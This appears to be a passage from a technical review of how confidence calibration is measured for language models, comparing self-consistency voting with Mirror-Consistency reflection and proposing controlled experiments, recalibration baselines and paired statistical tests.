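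Reweighting has a serious flaw. To see it, suppose a perfectly calibrated method answers 1,000 questions, with 95% confidence in half of its answers and 71% in the rest. Its accuracy is 83%, and its ECE is zero. The table applies the weights from the SVAMP example.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Right, reweighted | Wrong, reweighted | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 475 | 25 | 452.7 | 30.7 | 93.6% |
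| 0.71 | 355 | 145 | 338.3 | 178.3 | 65.5% |

Both groups now look overconfident, and the ECE is 0.035. A competing method with 79.1% accuracy and a genuine ECE of 0.02 would do better in the adjusted comparison.

The adjustment adds mistakes while leaving the confidence scores as they were, whereas a calibrated method that made more mistakes would report lower confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues state the assumption that this requires: among right answers, and among wrong ones, the distribution of confidence should be comparable at the two accuracies. Two perfectly calibrated methods with different accuracies can't meet it. By Bayes' rule, calibration at a confidence level *c* means that

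$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{right})}{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If both methods had the same two confidence distributions, the last fraction would be the same for both, and the equation could hold for only one value of *a*.

The distortion grows with the accuracy gap. For Qwen2.5-72B on TriviaQA, reweighting from 71.7% accuracy to 41.4% added 0.194 to the ECE. The same reweighting would have raised a perfectly calibrated model's ECE from zero to roughly 0.19, if its confidence differed by about as much between right and wrong answers. The increase is therefore poor evidence that the larger model was badly calibrated despite its raw score. On SVAMP, Mirror-Consistency came out ahead even though the distortion counts against it, so that conclusion is more reliable than the method used to reach it.

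Forecasters have met this problem before. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated one forecaster who had the best available information and another who added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96, respectively. When the evaluation covered only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the biased forecaster scored better. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a simpler case. For grocery items that sold no units on a given day, every forecast above zero was too high, however well the forecaster had estimated demand. Tichy recommends grouping the cases by forecast and comparing each group's forecasts with its outcomes, as a reliability diagram does.

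An earlier measure for question answering has a related weakness. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, resampled a system's predictions to give accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, and found that its ECE changed greatly. They proposed MacroCE, which averages the errors on right and wrong answers separately and gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\mu_1) + \mu_0\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

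Changing the mix of right and wrong answers doesn't affect MacroCE if the average confidence for each stays the same. The second form of the equation shows that the score depends only on the difference between these two averages, so it is useful for measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can't replace a measure of calibration. For example, a system that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, whether or not that confidence matches its accuracy.

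Comparing two methods only on questions that both get right or both get wrong avoids artificial weights, but it can bias the comparison. Suppose each method is right on 80 of 100 questions, and their errors are independent. One gives every answer 80% confidence and is perfectly calibrated. The other always gives 94%, so its ECE is 0.14. Both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, which leaves 68 questions with an accuracy of 94%. On those questions, the calibrated method has an ECE of 0.14 and the overconfident one has an ECE of almost zero. The methods were equally accurate on the full 100 questions, so the selection alone caused this reversal.

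Two methods that use the same model would share many more errors, so the bias would be smaller. But the discarded questions would be those where reflection changed whether the answer was right, which is where considering minority answers mattered most. Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend reweighting by default and instance alignment as a check, and report that in 79.2% of cases the two agreed on whether a reversal had occurred. Because both adjust the comparison by outcome, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

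Candidate-aligned calibration doesn't select or weight questions by outcome, but it does change what is measured, because each model must also judge an answer it may not have chosen. This made a large difference for vote shares, where in 35% of comparisons only the candidate-aligned ranking, of the three, reversed the raw ECE ranking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the method as a diagnostic, not a substitute for measuring a model's confidence in its own answers.

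### Separating calibration from discrimination

Even when accuracy does not change, ECE can improve because a system discards useful information. Setting *q* equal to *a* in the constant-confidence formula makes ECE zero, as scoring all ten invented answers 0.6 did. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on an image classifier. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images and used that number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the standard recalibration methods they tested, and accuracy stayed at 85.1%. The Brier score, computed over all possible labels, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. If only accuracy and ECE had been reported, the change would have looked like an improvement.

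The Brier score exposes the loss through the three terms into which the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it in 1973. For the ten invented answers, they were 0.025, 0.040 and 0.240. In general,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

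Many papers call the miscalibration term "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better. The resolution term rewards discrimination. The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a system whose confidence in every answer equals the average accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a useful forecast should beat that benchmark, which means its resolution must exceed its miscalibration.

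If a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*, its miscalibration is (*a* − *q*)², its resolution is zero, and the total is again *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). Setting *q* = *a* removes the miscalibration but leaves the resolution at zero.

The formula is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the three terms for stated confidence together differed from the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006, because a single bin contained a wide range of confidence scores. Vote shares avoid this problem because ten samples allow at most ten different values, so each value can have its own bin.

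*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies the decomposition to three kinds of confidence from small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions. The probe in the table is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state before the model answers. Accuracy was 28.2%, so the uncertainty term was 0.202 for all three.

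| Confidence score | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence but also twice the resolution, and the best Brier score. After recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy and never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. Its ECE was low largely because it was nearly the same for every answer. DINCO's black-box version may show a similar trade-off on SimpleQA, where its ECE and AUROC were both lower than those of the vote share and its Brier score was nearly the same.

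Poor ranking is the more serious fault, because recalibration can correct a score's scale but can't add ranking information that the score lacks. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model with 2 billion parameters answered 81% of the questions correctly. A classifier trained on the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22, while the model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07. But the classifier had a resolution of 0.064, compared with 0.012 for stated confidence. Perfect recalibration would remove the miscalibration term and leave Brier scores of about 0.09 for the classifier and 0.15 for stated confidence. The second figure is barely better than the 0.16 that the paper reports for a constant score.

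In these examples, the competing scores apply to the same or nearly the same answers. The decomposition needs more care when a method changes the answers. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes that the uncertainty term in ordinary forecasting does not depend on the forecasts, since a weather forecaster has no influence on whether it rains. But a language model that scores its own answers does influence how many are right. When Qwen-turbo's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 79.1% to 83.0%, the uncertainty term fell from 0.165 to 0.141. If calibration and discrimination had stayed the same, this drop alone would have improved the Brier score by 0.024.

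Comparing miscalibration and resolution separately removes that contribution, but accuracy still affects both. More correct answers reduce an overconfident system's miscalibration, just as they reduce its ECE. Resolution cannot exceed *a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as accuracy, *a*, rises above 50%. Dividing resolution by *a*(1 − *a*) corrects for that limit. The agreement score of Ghosh and colleagues and the classifier of Alves and Vermeersch both had a resolution of 0.064, but this was 31% of the maximum for the agreement score and 42% for the classifier.

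## Experiments that would isolate the effect on confidence

Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency and Mirror-Consistency as whole systems, so the answers and confidence scores changed together. Correcting for accuracy afterwards can distort the comparison, as happens when accuracy-controlled metrics reweight right and wrong answers. A better experiment would hold the answers fixed and change only the votes used to calculate confidence.

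### Crossing answers with votes

For each question, the experimenter draws ten independent samples and, separately, ten samples with reflection. Each set has its own majority answer, and either set can score either answer. Confidence is the share of the chosen set *S* that supports the given answer *a*, whether or not that answer won there:

$$c_S(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S}\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

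If 40 is the most common answer to the bicycle question among the independent samples, but only two of the ten reflective samples end in 40, then the confidence in 40 based on the reflective votes is 0.2.

The answers and the votes used to measure confidence can each be independent or reflective, which gives four combinations. Ordinary self-consistency uses independent answers and independent votes, while Mirror-Consistency uses reflective answers and reflective votes. Huang and colleagues report only these two. Testing the mixed combinations would show the effect of changing only the answers or only the votes.

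Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 80 of them, both sets give the same answer, which is right 60 times and gets 90% of the independent votes and 80% of the reflective votes. On the other 20, the sets give different answers. The independent answer is right four times and gets 70% of the independent votes and 20% of the reflective votes. The reflective answer is right ten times and gets 20% of the independent votes and 60% of the reflective votes.

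| Answers | Votes | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 64% | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Reflective | Independent | 70% | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.236 | 0.60 |
| Independent | Reflective | 64% | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.184 | 0.69 |
| Reflective | Reflective | 70% | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.204 | 0.60 |

Let *E* be the ECE, with the source of the answers as its first subscript and the source of the votes as its second. The total change splits into three parts:

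$$E_{RR} - E_{II} = \underbrace{(E_{RI} - E_{II})}_{\text{answers}} + \underbrace{(E_{IR} - E_{II})}_{\text{confidence}} + \underbrace{(E_{RR} - E_{RI} - E_{IR} + E_{II})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In the example, this is −0.16 = −0.04 − 0.18 + 0.06. The interaction comes entirely from the 20 disputed questions, where each set gives most support to its own winner.

Accuracy is 64% both before and after reflection, so the effect on confidence matters here. ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.04, but AUROC does not change, so the reflective votes rank the answers exactly as the independent votes did. A lookup table that changed 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.7 to 0.20 would reduce ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.182, slightly better than the result from reflection. The four combinations rule out accuracy as an explanation for the better calibration, but they can't show that the model learned anything from the minority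 answers.

### Why the number of samples must match

Chance inflates the majority answer's vote share more in small samples. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the expected majority share for an even number of samples *m* is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{m+1}}\binom{m}{m/2}$$

which is 0.623 for ten samples and 0.588 for twenty.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves the general case. The winner's share can't be lower than the share of the model's most likely answer, which is correct on average. The winner's share is therefore too high on average whenever the model could have given another answer. *Valuing Winners* (2026) deals with the same bias in randomized experiments, where it is called the winner's curse. The treatment with the best average result tends to look better than it is.

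Huang and colleagues compared ten reflective answers with twenty independent ones. On evenly split questions, this difference in sample size would raise confidence on the reflective side by about 3.5 points even if reflection had no effect.

Binning adds a smaller bias. With twenty samples and ten bins, vote shares of 0.85 and 0.90 fall in the same bin, where an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that grouping different scores can hide calibration error but can't create it. With ten samples and ten bins, every possible share has its own bin.

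An experimenter who already has twenty independent samples can use all of them to estimate a score at ten samples. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) proves that averaging the score over every ten-sample subset gives an unbiased estimate that is at least as precise as using one random subset. The proof covers any bounded score for a single question that doesn't depend on the order of the samples, including accuracy and the question's contribution to the Brier score. ECE depends on all the questions at once, so it needs repeated random subsets, which Del and colleagues used for AUROC. Neither method works for reflective samples, because each sample depends on the ones before it.

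Even with matched counts, the two-by-two design is still biased. Using the same set of votes to choose an answer and measure confidence in it inflates that confidence, because the set includes the lucky votes that made the answer win. Measuring confidence with the other set removes this inflation. On the evenly split question, that change would lower expected confidence from 0.623 to 0.5 even if "reflection" were only a second batch of independent samples. An overconfident model would then seem better calibrated even though reflection had no effect.

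The experimenter can fix this by choosing answers with one pair of sets and scoring them with a fresh pair. Each independent set takes ten calls and each reflective set takes up to 19, so the two pairs take up to 58 calls per question, or about 44,500 for 768 questions. The experimenter should also run the whole analysis with independent samples in place of the reflective ones. All three effects should then be close to zero, and if they aren't, the design has a fault.

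*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier design that pairs such a null test with positive controls, which are conditions where an effect certainly exists. Here, when the majority answer is wrong, a positive control could show the model a correct worked solution as the dissenting answer. If confidence in the majority answer doesn't fall, a null result in other conditions is only weak evidence that dissent has no effect.

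### Control arms

Mirror-Consistency is hard to control because a change to one checklist alters every later sample. A simpler version would generate ten independent samples per question and keep them fixed. The model would see one reasoning path that led to the majority answer and one that led to a minority answer, write a single checklist, and then generate ten new answers with that checklist in the prompt. Every condition could start from the same fixed samples, with the full algorithm included as a separate condition.

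| Control arm | What changes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal computing budget | More independent samples, no reflection | A gain from extra computation |
| Two agreeing paths | The model compares two solutions with the same answer | A gain from rereading any solutions, or from a longer prompt |
| Irrelevant or shuffled dissent | The dissent comes from another question, or its steps are out of order | A gain from the presence of dissent, whatever its content |
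| Generic caution | The prompt asks for extra care and shows no solutions | A general drop in confidence |
| Swapped order | The minority path comes first | A preference for one position |
| Recalibrated vote share | A fitted function adjusts the independent votes | A correction of scale alone |

The equal-budget arm should match tokens as well as calls, because the model reads two full solutions in each comparison. Its votes should be scored twice, once with all the samples to show what the same budget can achieve, and once with subsets of ten to remove the difference in sample size.

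The published prompt needs a change for the arm with agreeing paths. Huang and colleagues tell the model to output a stop marker if the two solutions do not differ, so a model that obeyed would produce no checklist. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results would cancel any preference for "Solution 1", and the difference between the two orders would measure that preference.

Replacing the dissenting solution with a solution to some other problem removes both the rival answer and the argument for it. Shuffling the dissenting solution's steps but leaving its final answer in place removes only the argument. If confidence falls as much with shuffled steps as with intact ones, the model is responding to the existence of a rival answer, which the vote counts already record.

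A generic warning to be careful should have its own arm, because wording alone can change calibration. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, compared four ways of asking five models for their confidence on short factual questions. Replacing the plainest request with another consistently improved ECE but barely changed accuracy or the ranking of answers by confidence. A warning might have the same effect on a vote share by making the samples more varied. It should go where the checklist would go and be about as long.

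### Recalibrated votes as the baseline

Since reflection may only correct the scale of confidence, it has to compete with recalibration, which comes in several forms. Platt scaling fits two numbers, α and β, to the vote share *s*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on the held-out questions. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence by a single number, which works poorly for vote shares. A unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so its confidence stays at 1 whatever the divisor. Dividing by a positive number also preserves the sign of the log-odds, so a score above 0.5 can't fall below 0.5.

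*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives an example of that second limit. It fitted each method on 1,000 labelled items. For Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in judging how emotionally aroused a text is, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.475 to 0.025, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.176. The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, about the same as answering 0.5 every time would give.

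Isotonic regression needs a modest number of labels. Wu and colleagues applied it to the stated confidence of GPT-oss-120B, which had an ECE of 0.642 on 1,000 test questions before adjustment.

| Labelled questions | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE afterwards | 0.239 | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Most of the gain arrives by 50 questions. The rise at 100 probably reflects which questions happened to be in the sample.

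Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared recalibration methods on a small model that chooses from a list of options. Temperature scaling was close to its best with ten labelled items per group of questions, while Platt scaling needed about 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. This order agrees with the theory of Kumar and colleagues, in which histogram binning needs more labels as the number of distinct scores grows. Vote shares from ten samples need at most ten bins, but accuracy is still hard to estimate for rare scores. If only 50 questions have a share of 0.5, the standard error of their accuracy is about seven percentage points. Platt scaling is therefore a sensible main baseline, with isotonic regression as a check. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) applies both to the vote share of a panel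 of agents.

The questions used to fit the recalibration must not reappear in the test. The analyst can divide the 768 questions into five parts, fit on four, apply the result to the fifth, and rotate. This may still overstate the benefit of recalibration, because all five parts come from the same dataset. Khan and Misri refitted 33 versions of their model. Recalibration helped 31 of them when the held-out items were a random selection, but only 21 when the held-out items were an entire dataset. A fair test would report results for both kinds of held-out items.

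Reflective votes should go through the same recalibration. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which tests models that describe the internal states of other models, found that recalibration brought nearly every method to a low ECE, after which the methods differed in AUROC. If reflective votes outperform independent votes before recalibration but not after it, reflection changed the scale of the confidence scores. That could still be worthwhile when a developer has no labelled questions to recalibrate with. If reflective votes still have the better Brier score and AUROC after recalibration, they carry information that the independent votes lack.

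### Reporting the uncertainty

With 768 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error of accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{768}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. Treating two methods as if they had answered different questions gives their difference a standard error of about 2.0 points, too large to detect most of the accuracy gains that Huang and colleagues report.

The methods answered the same questions, however, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, in which *dᵢ* is the difference between the two scores on question *i*:

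$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d_i)}{n}}$$

If reflection corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 2.6 points. The paired standard error is 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 4.2, whereas the unpaired interval would include zero.

ECE and AUROC have no such simple formula, so a paired bootstrap is the practical choice. The analyst draws 768 questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's results from every arm together, recalculates every measure and difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Yang and colleagues did this with 2,000 repetitions when they compared models at equal accuracy. The analyst has to resample whole questions because ten samples from one question are not independent observations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations,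 resamples whole questions for this reason.

ECE is also too high in small groups, because the accuracy of each bin is a noisy estimate. When Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated confidence, the 95th percentile of ECE was about 0.05 for a group of 681 items and 0.20 for a group of 25. Any ECE for a subgroup should be reported with this chance level. Kumar and colleagues also describe an estimator from meteorology that removes much of the bias.

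The experiments should also check whether the choice of bins changes the ECE. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) recalculated the ECE of stated confidence with 10, 15 and 20 bins, using bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers, and the result stayed between 0.272 and 0.279. Shares from ten samples give the same ECE with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width, provided that rounding doesn't push a share across an edge, but bins with equal numbers of answers may group different shares together.

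The experiments should report the Brier score, AUROC and signed overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) alongside ECE. Signed overconfidence shows whether reflection reduced overconfidence or underconfidence, which ECE can't distinguish. It can't replace ECE, though, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others.

With so many arms and measures, some results will be favourable by chance. The experimenters should name one main outcome in advance, such as the change in the Brier score on fixed answers after recalibration, and correct the tests of the other outcomes for multiple comparisons. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* recorded sixteen numerical predictions before the analyses that would test them. Five failed, and three of those failures led to a claim being rewritten or withdrawn.

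### Questions and models to separate

**Unanimous and split votes.** Unanimous questions have no minority path to show, so averaging over all questions dilutes any effect. If 80% of 768 questions are unanimous, an effect can appear in only about 154. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) groups questions by the majority's share of 16 samples, with boundaries at 0.50 and 0.75, and a similar division would work here.

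The frozen samples can define the groups, but the experiment should compare later votes with a fresh independent draw, not the frozen ones. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time will appear in all ten samples about 35% of the time. Its share in a second draw will average 90%, so confidence in the "unanimous" group falls even without any reflection.

An experiment that compares right and wrong dissent at the same vote split needs a third group for questions where both the majority and minority answers are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) is uninformative within each group because the grouping fixes the majority's accuracy at either 0% or 100%. The experiment should instead compare the average change in confidence across groups and control arms.

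Open and multiple-choice questions produce different kinds of dissent, and pooling them can be misleading. In Khan and Misri's data, confidence was too low on questions with three to five options and too high on questions with at least eleven. The pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average across groups was 0.143, and using a single temperature for all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. Recalibration therefore needs to be fitted, or at least checked, separately for each format.

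The test should include current models that reason at length, ideally with reasoning both on and off. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, Qwen3-8B produced 522 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 339 with it on, so there were fewer different answers to reflect on. These models also need questions harder than grade-school arithmetic for their votes to split.

These divisions increase the number of questions required. Suppose the difference in Brier contribution between two arms has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 with 80% power then requires (2.8 × 0.15/0.01)², or about 1,760 questions. If votes split on only a fifth of questions and the effect exists only on those, the experimenters would have to screen about 8,800 questions to find that many with split votes.

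### Results that would support each view

If counting votes is enough, reflective votes should add nothing once the independent votes have been recalibrated. To establish this, the interval for the difference in Brier score should lie within a margin fixed in advance, such as ±0.01, and AUROC should show no meaningful gain. An interval from −0.03 to 0.03 would leave the question open, even though it includes zero. If reflection beat raw vote shares but only matched recalibrated ones, counting would be enough for anyone with a few hundred labelled questions to recalibrate with.

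To show that examining disagreement helps, an experiment would have to find a better Brier score and AUROC on the same answers, and the improvement would have to remain after recalibration. Confidence in the majority answer should also fall more when the minority answer is correct than when it is wrong, regardless of which solution comes first. That difference should shrink when the solution steps are shuffled and disappear when the minority answer comes from another question. If generic caution or two agreeing reasoning paths worked equally well, the content of the minority answers would not explain the gain.

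The sceptical view is that one model's dissent is too weak a check. If so, most of the remaining overconfidence should be in unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, where shared errors leave little dissent to consider. An experiment could test this by adding an arm in which a different model supplies the dissenting reasoning path. If this lowered confidence in wrong unanimous answers much more than in right ones, while drawing more samples from the original model did not, the limit would be that the dissent comes from the same model.

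This last result could occur even if reflection helps on split votes. Reflection would then improve confidence on questions where the model's answers already disagree, but leave its most confident errors unchanged. How much overall calibration improved would depend on the sizes of the two groups.
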